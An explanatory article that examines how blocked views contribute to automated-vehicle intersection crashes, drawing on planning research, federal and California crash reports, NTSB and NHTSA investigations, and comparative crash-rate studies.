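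Creeping forward helps at a building corner, though not behind a truck in the opposing turn lane. McGill and colleagues made their car slow in proportion to its remaining distance from the junction, so that it spent more time where the view was good. In trials with one-tenth-scale model cars, this method took 5.9 s on average to make a fully automated turn, against 3.8 s for a car that followed a simple rule of going as soon as it detected a gap. The two methods avoided contact in almost the same share of turns, 77 and 75 percent, but each had only 20 to 30 trials. The slower method had a clearer advantage in other settings of the same experiments.

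On narrow streets, a car that creeps to the edge of the crossing road may still see too little to cross safely. *Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles* (Narksri, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2021) models two 5 m wide roads that cross between walls, with a sensor 2 m behind the car's nose. When the nose reaches the edge of the crossing road, the paper's formula gives a view of only 5.6 m along that road, measured from the center of the junction. A car 5 m long must travel 10 m to get across, which takes 3.2 s from rest at 2 m/s². A hidden car at the local speed limit of 8.3 m/s covers 26 m in that time.

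By the same formula, the sensor sees far enough only once the vehicle's nose is about 1.75 m into the crossing road, a third of the way across. A driver on that road may have to swerve around the vehicle.

### How a standoff arises

If a car has to move its nose forward to see whether the road is clear, a planner that requires a clear road before moving will keep it stopped indefinitely. Narksri and colleagues showed this in simulation with a planner that always assumes a vehicle is coming at constant speed from just beyond the visible road. Where the roads were 5 m wide, the car stopped at the edge of the junction and was still there when the simulation ended at 20 s. Where they were 15 m wide, the car crossed without stopping under the same planner.

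Moving the sensor from the roof to the front bumper also kept the paper's own planner from having to stop and wait at the narrow junction. It crossed at a minimum speed of 1.8 m/s.

That planner resolves the standoff by assuming that hidden drivers respond to the car's nose, which they can see before the car's sensor can detect them. After a short reaction delay, the simulated drivers yield if they can do so without braking too sharply, and otherwise slow down. Narksri and colleagues based this behavior on 232 real crossings by 18 drivers in Nagoya, most of whom slowed down, though some drove straight through at a steady speed. The recordings show how people approach blind junctions, but the researchers added the assumption that drivers yield because they see a waiting car, which would not hold for a distracted driver.

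*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes another approach, tested at a T-junction where parked trucks hide part of the oncoming lane. The worst-case planner used for comparison always froze there because it let the area that hidden traffic might occupy keep growing over time, as if the car would see nothing new on the way. The proposed planner accounts for what the car will be able to see from positions further on. It waited for a visible vehicle to leave, edged in, and accelerated once the road was clear.

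Neither remedy helps the car facing the delivery truck much, but that car can wait for the truck to leave. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* simulated this choice. A car turning left across two lanes waited until an opposing left-turning vehicle no longer blocked its view, while a comparison car that knew where every vehicle was could cross safely without waiting.

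If left-turning vehicles are queued opposite, another may take the truck's place as soon as it leaves. Shetty and colleagues asked how long a car would have to watch an empty stretch of lane before concluding that traffic was light enough to risk the turn. They based the acceptable risk on the San Francisco intersection with the most crashes of this type, and got 443 s, or about 170 s if the car could also brake or accelerate to avoid a collision. Either wait would last several signal cycles.

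I would not lean on the exact figure.

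## Which real collisions have been attributed to a blocked view?

The distances and timings that these calculations need are rarely available for real crashes. Most public information about crashes involving automated driving systems comes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to file since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Each report has a few fixed fields, such as the car's speed and any injuries, and a short narrative that the company writes. In at least four of the crashes that Waymo has reported, another vehicle hid a road user from the Waymo car until shortly before the collision.

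| Crash | What hid whom | Speed listed for the Waymo car | Injuries listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, September 2023 | A city bus hid a passenger car | 8 mph | None |
| San Francisco, February 2024 | A delivery truck hid a cyclist | 11 mph | Minor |
| Phoenix, March 2024 | A stopped SUV hid a car turning left | 25 mph | Minor |
| Santa Monica, January 2026 | A stopped SUV hid a child on foot | 6 mph | Minor |

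These are the dates of the crashes. Nyberg and colleagues, who cite the first three as examples of occlusion, use the dates of the reports instead, giving October 2023 for the bus and April 2024 for Phoenix. The 6 mph figure for Santa Monica is roughly the car's speed when it hit the child; it had been traveling at about 17 mph. The other three speeds could be from impact or from before braking.

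### A bus and a delivery truck in San Francisco

The bus crash is the least documented. Platform Aeronaut, a site that tracks robotaxi fleets, republishes the federal reports, and its *Report 30270-6405* (2023) appears to describe this crash. At 7:12 p.m., a Waymo car heading west came to a full stop at a stop sign while a city bus crossed the junction eastbound. The Waymo car began to move while the bus was still crossing and collided with a passenger car that the bus had hidden.

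A 12 m bus crossing at 5 m/s takes 2.4 s to pass any one point. Waiting for the bus to pass would have delayed the Waymo car by a few seconds at most, though the report doesn't establish whether the hidden car would have been in view by then.

The February 2024 crash happened at a four-way stop where 17th Street meets Mississippi Street. According to the narrative Waymo sent to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7075* (2024), a delivery truck and a Waymo car faced each other across the intersection. The truck had arrived first and went first. The Waymo car then took its turn, driving straight ahead while the truck was still in the middle of the intersection. As the car passed the truck's rear, a cyclist who had been riding behind the truck came into view, turning sharply left across the car's path. The car braked heavily but hit the cyclist before it could stop.

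In this crash, the cyclist was turning left and the Waymo car was oncoming. The truck hid them from each other, as in the opening scene with the motorcycle, but with the roles reversed.

The listed 11 mph could be the car's speed before braking or its speed at contact. A car that starts braking after 0.2 s and then slows at 8 m/s² stops from 11 mph in about 2.5 m. If 11 mph was the speed before braking, such a car would have stopped in time unless the cyclist first appeared within that distance of the point of contact. If it was the speed at contact, the car had been going faster, and the cyclist may have been in view for longer. Waymo changed the listed speed in an update to its first report, but didn't explain in the narrative which speed the new figure is.

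Public agencies confirmed only the basic facts of the crash, and their statements did not mention the truck or the stop sign. The fire department told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that a 911 call came in at 2:43 p.m., nine minutes after the crash time in Waymo's report, and that paramedics did not take the cyclist to hospital. The police said the injuries were not life-threatening.

Waymo gave two accounts of the collision. In its press statement, printed by Wessling (2024) in *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident*, the cyclist followed quickly behind the truck and crossed into the car's path. The federal report adds the left turn and asserts that the cyclist entered the junction without stopping or yielding. Neither includes the cyclist's own account.

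### Stopped queues in Phoenix and Tempe

In the Phoenix collision, a stopped SUV blocked the view. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7421* (2024), the Waymo car was in the right-hand of two southbound lanes, approaching a street that joined from the right. The SUV, in the left lane, had stopped short of the junction behind backed-up traffic. An oncoming car turned left through the gap in front of the SUV and crossed the Waymo car's lane.

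A car turning out from behind an SUV leaves even less time to react than a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. If the Waymo car was passing the SUV with 1 m between them and the turning car was doing 10 mph, the turning car needed only about 0.22 s to get from the edge of the SUV into the Waymo car's path. By the formula used for the pedestrian, with a 0.2 s delay before braking, the Waymo car would have had to be going slower than 1 mph to be certain of avoiding the other car, wherever the Waymo car was when the other car appeared. That is too slow for a taxi to drive past every queue. The gap in front of the SUV was a better warning than anything the sensors could detect behind it, because drivers often stop short of a side street to keep it clear, which invites other drivers to turn through.

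A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 24 March 2017 followed almost the same pattern. An Uber test Volvo, in self-driving mode with a safety operator at the wheel, was going straight through a junction in the right-hand lane at about 38 mph, just under the limit. Traffic had backed up in the two lanes to its left. A Honda turned left across all three lanes, and the collision tipped the Volvo onto its side. Nobody was seriously injured.

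Tempe police cited the Honda's driver for failing to yield, but she told them the last lane had looked clear when she began to cross. Uber's operator said the line of stopped traffic had created a blind spot. By both accounts, blocked sightlines played a part. The Volvo's speed past the queue also mattered, because at 38 mph even the quick automated car from the earlier examples needs 21 m to stop, about twice the distance it needs at 25 mph. Researchers have since rebuilt this crash in simulation.

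### The child in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica crash has the fullest record because a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigated it and had video. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on footage from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera.

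At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, then turned left onto 24th Street and headed north, empty. Behind it, five vehicles were queuing in the southbound lane for the stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, on the side away from the Waymo car. She moved toward the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the next one in the queue, a Chevrolet Suburban, which is a tall SUV. The Waymo car was going 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

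NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice opening the agency's own investigation five days after the crash, describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. Many later accounts repeat this, but the video shows a queue at a stop sign. A planner that slowed for double-parked vehicles but not for ordinary queues would have had no reason to slow for this one, although NHTSA also lists several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the guard (*Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*).

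Within days, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

Those figures fit the video evidence fairly well. At 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.6 s and 3.2 m, and the car would have stopped within another half meter. The girl crossed from the car's left and reached its right headlight, so she had covered most of the car's width. If she ran at 3 m/s and the car passed 1 m from the Suburban, she was in view for roughly 0.8 s, which leaves 0.2 s for the car to detect her and start braking. Her speed and the clearance are guesses, and a slower run or a wider gap would have given the car more time to react.

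Using its model of human driving, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, a comparison most news reports repeated. Waymo's post does not give the model's inputs, but they can be partly recovered. If the person and the car brake equally hard, the person would hit her at 14 mph and the car at 6 mph if the person started braking about a quarter of a second later.

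Waymo's comparison sets a demanding standard for a human driver. A driver with the average reaction time of 1.3 s would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph, unless the car itself had been slow to brake.

The comparison puts the human driver in the same place at 17 mph when the girl appears, so it tests only reactions and leaves out what a driver does beforehand. A careful driver who had just pulled away from a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down.

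The Waymo car braked from 17 mph and was still doing 6 mph when it hit the girl. With the same delay and braking rate, whatever their values, it would have stopped in time from any speed up to √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph, so driving about 1 mph slower would have avoided hitting her. Waymo's modelled human reacts later and would have needed to be driving at roughly 13 mph or less. An attentive person driving past the queue at 12 mph would therefore have done better than the Waymo car did at 17 mph.

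This argument relies partly on hindsight. If the girl had come out when the car was a couple of meters closer, it would have hit her even if it had been going 15 mph, and guarding against a running child at every distance requires driving below 5 mph. Slowing near a school therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Still, the car had access to most of the warnings a careful driver would have used, since it had stopped at the school about a minute earlier.

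The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably over the lower limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the car could also have left the 15 mph zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph by the time the girl appeared. This would have required an acceleration of about 0.9 m/s², which is gentle for a car that has just turned out of a stop. The NTSB gives no speed for the 15 mph zone, so it is unclear whether the car was speeding there.

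In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who directs an autonomous vehicle program at the University of San Francisco, defended the car's speed. He said that Waymo cars keep to speed limits, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that a faster impact would have been much more severe. Both points are reasonable, but they compare the car with typical drivers, and NHTSA is asking whether it drove appropriately.

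NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26001, on 28 January 2026. It is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a process that can lead to a recall, and it covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

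The agency then asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, how often the fleet drives through such zones, and what the company thinks the causes were. Waymo replied, but the answers are blank in the public copy of its reply.

The investigation had produced no published outcome by 9 November 2026. A Reuters report published that day in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentioned it only as a probe opened in January. The report was about a separate inquiry into whether a Waymo software fix had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The NTSB's account, dated 3 March, does not determine the probable cause of the Santa Monica crash.

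### Two Cruise crashes

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, was making an unprotected left turn when an oncoming vehicle hit its rear right side. Nothing had hidden the oncoming vehicle, though the crash is easy to mistake for an occlusion. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes that vehicle as traveling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns only, where the limit was 25 mph.

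The Cruise software tracked the other vehicle and predicted that it would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other driver then left the turn lane, went straight, and hit the Cruise car, which had stopped in the junction. The error was in the prediction, and a perfect view would not have corrected it. Braking partway through the turn also made things worse, as it does when a rider appears from behind a truck.

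According to the police report, the other driver was most at fault. Cruise nevertheless switched off unprotected left turns across its fleet, shrank the area where its cars drove, and installed new software on 6 July. It concluded that the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), recall number 22E-072, covers 80 driving systems. Cruise called the filing voluntary and said NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the proper way to inform the public.

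According to the same filing, Cruise's cars had made over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns before the update, with one such incident. A single incident is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in several million. Cruise also counted only events like this one, so the figure isn't its rate of left-turn collisions, and it has no bearing on turns with a blocked view.

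The company's crash with a fire engine on 17 August 2023 is a better candidate. A Cruise taxi carrying a passenger entered a San Francisco junction on a green light as the engine, on an emergency call, came through on the cross street. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that were not severe. Cruise said at the time that buildings on the corner hid the engine until it was very close to the junction, and that its path was harder to predict because it was using the oncoming lane to get around traffic. According to Cruise, the car had detected the siren and begun to brake.

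By Cruise's account, a blocked view and a prediction problem both contributed to the collision. The siren gave the car some warning of a fire engine it could not see, because sound travels around corners that block light, but the car was still in the junction when the engine arrived.

### What a company's own account can establish

The federal narratives are good evidence for the basic facts: that a crash happened, that the automated system was driving, roughly how the vehicles were moving, and what stood between them. The reporting company knows that police, passengers or a passing camera may contradict it on these points. Platform Aeronaut attaches to each report a notice that involvement in a crash does not establish fault or amount to a finding by NHTSA.

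The crash reports are much weaker evidence of cause. The claim that a vehicle hid the other road user comes from Waymo in the bus, truck and Phoenix cases, and Nyberg and colleagues took it from Waymo's reports, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it. Crash reports also leave out drivers who met the same truck and waited. They therefore can't support the paper's inference that the situations must have been hard for people and machines alike because neither side avoided the collision. Test fleets do record a few cases in which a blocked view didn't lead to a crash. Nyberg and colleagues mention 11 occasions in Apple's 2023 report to California when the safety driver took over because a sensor's view was obstructed.

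A collision attributed to a blocked view can also involve a perception failure that the written account doesn't reveal. In its report on the cyclist, Waymo wrote that the cyclist became visible and that the car detected them and braked heavily, but it gave no times. Waymo could have truthfully written the same sentences if the software had taken a full second to register the cyclist after the front wheel came into view. The truck and the slow detection would then both have contributed to the collision, but Waymo's engineers could fix only the detection.

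Even exact times would not show how much of a crash was due to the blocked view and how much to earlier decisions, such as the car's speed. In Santa Monica, the Suburban did hide the girl and the car probably reacted quickly, but a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. Whether to blame the blocked view or driving too fast past a school depends on what one expects of a careful driver, and the company that operates the car has a stake in the answer.

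Omissions are harder to spot than errors. The most serious example involves a different kind of crash. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. Wessling recounts that California revoked Cruise's permits after officials said the company had withheld footage of the dragging, an accusation Cruise disputed. Nothing suggests that Waymo left out anything comparable in the four crashes here, but a reader couldn't tell from the narratives alone.

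Secondhand accounts add their own errors. According to Newton, the NTSB's preliminary page found that the Waymo car did not behave recklessly and that its system detected the child. The page contains neither finding. It reports that the car braked and that every aspect of the crash remains under investigation.

California's crash form, as seen in a Waymo filing published by the California DMV (2026), has a box for "vision obscurement" among the factors associated with a collision. The fields that Platform Aeronaut reproduces from the federal reports cover weather, road type and the car's movement, so any mention of a blocked view is left to the narrative. The company fills in both reports, and a tick in the California box records only that something obstructed somebody's view.

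Better evidence exists. For Santa Monica, NHTSA asked Waymo for video starting 30 seconds before contact and for renderings of the car's planned path, its predictions for nearby road users and everyone's speed. Recordings like these show when any part of a person first came into view, when the software registered a person, and when the brakes came on. For the cyclist in San Francisco and the turning car in Phoenix, the same kind of recordings would show how much of the time available to react the car used.

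## How often does a blocked view play a part, and do automated cars do better than people?

The crashes that companies have attributed to blocked views don't show how common such crashes are. For human drivers in the United States, the figure usually cited is 7.8 percent of intersection crashes. There is no equivalent figure for automated cars, but there is now good evidence on how often some of them crash at intersections in general.

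### What the 7.8 percent counts

Investigators for the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey visited US crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. They generally recorded one "critical reason" per crash, the immediate reason for the event that made the collision unavoidable. *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010), a report for NHTSA, covers crashes in which the vehicle assigned the critical reason was turning or crossing at an intersection. Investigators attributed the critical reason to a driver in an estimated 756,570 of these crashes, and in 58,702 of those the reason was "turned with obstructed view". These national estimates are based on 2,102 and 155 investigated crashes, respectively.

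A crash falls into this category when the driver could not clearly see approaching traffic, typically because another vehicle in traffic blocked the view, similar to the example of the truck in the opposing turn lane. About 55,300 of the 58,702 crashes in this category were left turns, so an obstructed view was the critical reason in roughly 11 percent of all left-turn crashes in the survey. About 22,700 of those 55,300 crashes happened at traffic signals.

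The 7.8 percent figure leaves out crashes that investigators attributed to the vehicle, the surroundings or an unknown reason. With those included, it falls to 7.5 percent. Choi also warns that the critical reason is subjective, may not be the cause of the crash and doesn't assign fault. People often quote the figure loosely, as Kahn and colleagues do when they describe it as the share of all intersection-related collisions caused by an incorrect decision to turn with an obstructed view.

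Choi calculates that this reason was 335 times as common in intersection-related crashes as in others. The ratio mostly reflects the definitions, since drivers rarely turn across traffic away from intersections.

The survey probably undercounts blocked views. Investigators almost never assigned this reason to a driver who was going straight, and they recorded only one reason per crash, so a blocked view went uncounted whenever something else seemed more important. In many of Czarnecki's videos of obstructed crashes on straight crossing paths, a driver had run a red light, and the survey's investigators would probably have recorded an "illegal maneuver" for those crashes. The survey also included only crashes in which a passenger vehicle was towed because of damage, which would exclude most collisions with pedestrians. However, some blocked views may be overreported, because a driver who has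 just turned into someone's path has a reason to mention the truck that was in the way.

Drivers aged 55 and over had a quarter of the intersection crashes in the survey but only 13 percent of those where an obstructed view was the critical reason. Perhaps they wait longer when their view is blocked. Investigators may also have been more willing to conclude that an older driver had failed to look.

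### What California's crash reports show

In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reports that companies filed with the California DMV between April 2018 and January 2024. They kept only the 322 crashes in which the car was in autonomous mode and one other party was involved. In 191 of these, one vehicle ran into the back of another.

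Only 17 of the 322 crashes were between vehicles on crossing or turning paths. In seven, a vehicle turned left across the path of one coming from the side, and in another seven both vehicles were going straight. In one, a vehicle turned left into the path of another. In the remaining two, a vehicle turned left across the path of an oncoming one, as in the motorcycle example. Forty percent of the crossing and turning crashes caused at least moderate damage, compared with about 17 percent of all crashes.

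Li and colleagues then analyzed the causes of 15 of the 17 crashes, leaving out two whose location was unclear. Their method starts from what a driver visibly did wrong, such as moving too early, and works back to the contributing factors. In nine of the 15 crashes the driver ran a stop sign or a red light, and ten happened at night. They list a temporary obstruction of view as a factor in 50 percent, presumably seven or eight crashes. In each of these, vehicles parked at the roadside blocked the view.

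**The blocked view in these crashes was the human driver's, not the automated car's.** Li and colleagues analyzed only the conventional vehicles' behavior because they had no access to how the automated cars perceived the scene or chose what to do. The 50 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that automated cars' blind spots contributed to half of their intersection crashes. The seven or eight crashes are also only about 2 percent of the 322.

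A row of parked cars often blocks the view both ways, so some of the automated cars may have had a poor view too. But a roof sensor can see over a parked car that hides the road from a driver, and the study doesn't show which automated cars had a clear view. Its analysis of causes also leaves out the crashes where a hidden person is most at risk, the 20 with cyclists and one with a pedestrian among the 322.

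Test drivers' interventions are another possible source of evidence. Apple reported 11 for 2023 in which the sensors' field of view "was obstructed", which could mean a truck in the next lane or dirt on a lens. Nyberg and colleagues, who quote the count, give neither Apple's total number of disengagements nor its mileage, so the 11 can't be converted into a share of disengagements or a rate per mile. A higher count might also reflect a more cautious safety driver rather than a car with more blind spots.

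### Crash rates at intersections

Comparing automated cars with people requires mileage as well as crashes, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies have had to report far more minor contacts than people do, so the researchers read 736 federal crash narratives from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that about 22 percent would or might have been reported.

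Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. For crashes in which one vehicle hits another from the side or at an angle, Waymo's rate was 61 percent lower.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It bases the human crash rate on police-reported crashes in the same cities and adjusts for the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The method follows peer-reviewed work by the company's researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which sorts crashes into 11 types.

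The table shows both comparisons for the crash types most similar to the hidden-hazard cases. "Expected" means the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. For the smaller data set, the expected numbers are calculated from the published rates.

| Crash type | Injury crashes in 271 million miles: expected | Actual | Police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles: expected | Actual |
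|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections (T-bone and angle crashes in the smaller data set) | 404 | 15 | 59 | 23 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 2.5 | 3 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 2.5 | 1 |

Both comparisons leave out freeways and count crashes regardless of who was at fault. In the smaller data set, the numbers for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are too low to draw a conclusion from either way.

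In Waymo's figures, intersection injury crashes are 96 percent below the human level, a much larger gap than the 61 percent Teoh and colleagues found. The two crash categories don't match exactly, and Waymo's data include 18 more months of driving. The difference in crash severity probably explains more of the gap, because Teoh and colleagues included crashes that only damaged the vehicles.

By stopping, an automated car may also turn some crashes that would have caused injuries into minor ones. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that when two vehicles on straight crossing paths collided, the automated one was stationary in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the shares were 42 percent for automated vehicles and 5 percent for human-driven ones.

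Some of the injury gap arises because driverless cars often have nobody in them to hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Empty cars can't explain the whole gap, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo reports 12 intersection crashes with an airbag deployment where it expected 241. The airbag comparison also avoids a weakness of the injury figures, which is that Waymo raises the human numbers to account for unreported crashes.

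### A smaller share of turning crashes

Jang mainly compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share for driverless cars, 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to include.

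A language model sorted the crashes by reading the companies' narratives, and the federal data have no field for checking whether it identified turning crashes correctly. If it never put other kinds of crash in this category, it would have had to miss more than half of the real turning crashes for the gap to disappear. As a stricter check, Jang counted every collision with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The automated cars' share was still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share, but the ratio rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive. Turning crashes therefore probably make up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, but this is not certain.

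Jang also discusses a 2024 analysis by Abdel-Aty and Ding that seems to point the other way. They matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, and found that crashes while turning were about twice as frequent for the first group. The two studies' results don't directly contradict each other, because driver assistance leaves a person in charge and the studies address different questions.

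Turning crashes could also make up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes without happening at a lower rate, if other drivers run into the back of automated cars more often. Waymo's mileage makes it unlikely that this fully explains the smaller share for its own cars, which accounted for about four-fifths of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison.

### Does the advantage extend to hidden road users?

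Most human intersection crashes have little to do with blocked views. Choi's largest category is "inadequate surveillance", at 44 percent, and distraction and inattention add another 11 percent. An automated car that monitors the road constantly could prevent a large share of these crashes without being any better than a human driver when a truck in the opposing lane blocks the view. So we can't assume that the 96 percent reduction in intersection injury crashes also applies to crashes with hidden road users.

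As a rough check, if 7.5 percent of the 404 expected injury crashes came from turning with an obstructed view, human drivers would have had about 30 such crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 intersection injury crashes of every kind, so even if a blocked view contributed to all of them, the total would be half the human estimate.

This conclusion holds as long as the true human share is above 3.7 percent. The survey is about 20 years old and covers tow-away crashes nationwide, so the share among injury crashes in Waymo's cities could be different. But since the survey probably undercounts blocked views, a share below 3.7 percent seems unlikely. Waymo's cars therefore probably have fewer blocked-view collisions with other vehicles per mile than people do. There is no comparable share for pedestrians stepping out between parked cars.

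The comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A careful driver, like the attentive one Waymo modelled for the Santa Monica crash, would be a harder standard to meet. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

Choi classes turning with an obstructed view as a decision error, along with misjudging a gap, which suggests that better sensors alone won't prevent it. An older IIHS analysis, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, estimated that accurate perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent only about a third of crashes. Waymo's 68 percent reduction is about twice that, so some of the gain probably comes from how cautiously its cars drive. A car also needs to be cautious when it can't see the lane it is about to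 cross.

These results don't apply to other companies and may not apply to new cities. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results show the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Counting the crashes

Calculating a rate for hidden hazards requires counting the crashes in which a blocked view played a part. The only routine evidence for this, as for individual crashes, is a tick box on California's form and whatever the company mentions in the narrative of its federal report.

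The Phoenix, San Francisco cyclist and Santa Monica crashes all involved a blocked view and caused minor injuries. If all three cars were driverless, the crashes should be among the 31 injury crashes that Waymo lists with vehicles at intersections, cyclists or pedestrians. About one in ten of those 31 would then have a known blocked view. That share is a minimum, because it includes only the cases that researchers or reporters happened to pick out.

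A language model could search every federal crash narrative for blocked views. Jang's already extracts the type of crash, the lighting, the junction and each vehicle's movement, and adding a field for obstructions would be simple. But narratives omit things. In at least 18 percent of the crashes where the federal form recorded an airbag deployment, the narrative didn't mention it. Jang could discover this only because the form has a separate airbag field, and it has none for a blocked view. The model's output also tended to follow the company's account. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model identified only seven.

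Teoh and colleagues add that nearly all the narratives they read had redactions, and that companies had blacked out some completely. Since June 2025 the Standing General Order has also set minimum levels of property damage for reporting, closer to those for police reports. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but a minor collision with a car that came out from behind a bus may now go unreported.

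### Counting the encounters that end safely

Figures for how often a car meets a hidden road user without crashing are harder to find. Waymo says that at its scale, situations such as pedestrians suddenly appearing from behind parked cars "happen regularly", but gives no number. Without one, nobody can convert seven pedestrian injuries into a rate per encounter.

For human drivers, studies that put recording equipment in ordinary people's cars come closer to measuring how often a blocked view leads to a crash. *Crash Factor Analysis in Intersection-Related Crashes Using SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study* (Jia, Guenther and Heydinger, 2021) examined visual obstructions in both crashes and near-crashes from one such study. Near-crashes include some cases in which someone reacted in time. A full count would also need the far more numerous turns in which the hidden lane was empty or the driver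 waited.

Operators could count how many of their own fleets' left turns began with part of the oncoming lane hidden, and how often a vehicle then came out of the hidden part. Software that traces lines of sight to find areas the car cannot see could also log both.

The number of turns matters because a company can choose its routes. If people made ten unprotected left turns in every 100 miles and a robotaxi fleet made two, with the same risk on each turn, the fleet would have 80 percent fewer left-turn crashes per mile without handling the turn any better. A company can change this number quickly, as Cruise did when it switched off unprotected left turns across its fleet in 2022. Jang's comparison has the same weakness, since cars that make fewer turns will have a smaller share of turning crashes.

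Choosing an easier route is a good way to prevent collisions, but a low crash rate per mile then doesn't show how well the car copes when it has to turn past a truck. Waymo's adjustment for location accounts for which parts of a city its cars drive in, but not which maneuvers they make there, and the data files it offers give miles by area.

The count of driverless unprotected left turns in Cruise's 2022 recall is closer to the data needed to compare automated cars with human drivers. It would be more useful if it separated turns made with a clear view of the oncoming lane from those made without one.

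## Can a car guarantee that it will not hit a road user it cannot see?

Even a very low crash rate over millions of miles doesn't show that the next turn past a truck is safe, so some researchers try to prove that each move is safe. Before each move, the car's software checks whether any road user who might be hidden could collide with it, and the car moves only if none could. Such a proof is possible, but it holds only if the sensors detect everything in plain view and hidden road users stay within limits the designers chose.

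### Checking a plan against everyone who might be hidden

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, developed a version of this check that later researchers have built on. The software first finds every place where the edge of the field of view crosses a lane, because a hidden vehicle could emerge there. It ignores edges that can't lead to a conflict, such as one that traffic crosses only on its way out of view.

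On each remaining edge, the software places a phantom road user, a hypothetical vehicle that represents whatever may be hidden there. The phantom covers every position across the edge and every speed from zero to 110 percent of the speed limit. It also covers any real vehicle farther back, because that vehicle would have to cross the edge to come into view.

The software then computes the phantom's reachable set, which contains every position it could occupy at a given time. The set is limited by how fast tires can change a vehicle's speed and direction, and by the lanes vehicles follow. Where the exact set would be hard to compute, the software overestimates it. This may delay the car, but a set that is too small could leave out a real vehicle.

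In the left turn with the delivery truck, the car can see 18 m of the oncoming lane beyond the conflict point. If hidden vehicles travel at up to 15 m/s, one at the edge of the view could reach the conflict point after 1.2 s and be 12 m past it after 2 s. It might also be slower or start farther back, so after 2 s the reachable set covers the whole lane up to 12 m past the conflict point. The front of a car turning from a standstill enters the oncoming lane at about that time, so the planner rejects the turn.

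A vehicle in view is much easier to plan around. Suppose the car measures an oncoming vehicle's speed as 10 m/s and assumes that the vehicle can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². After 2 s, the vehicle must be between 6 and 26 m farther along, and the lane behind it may be free.

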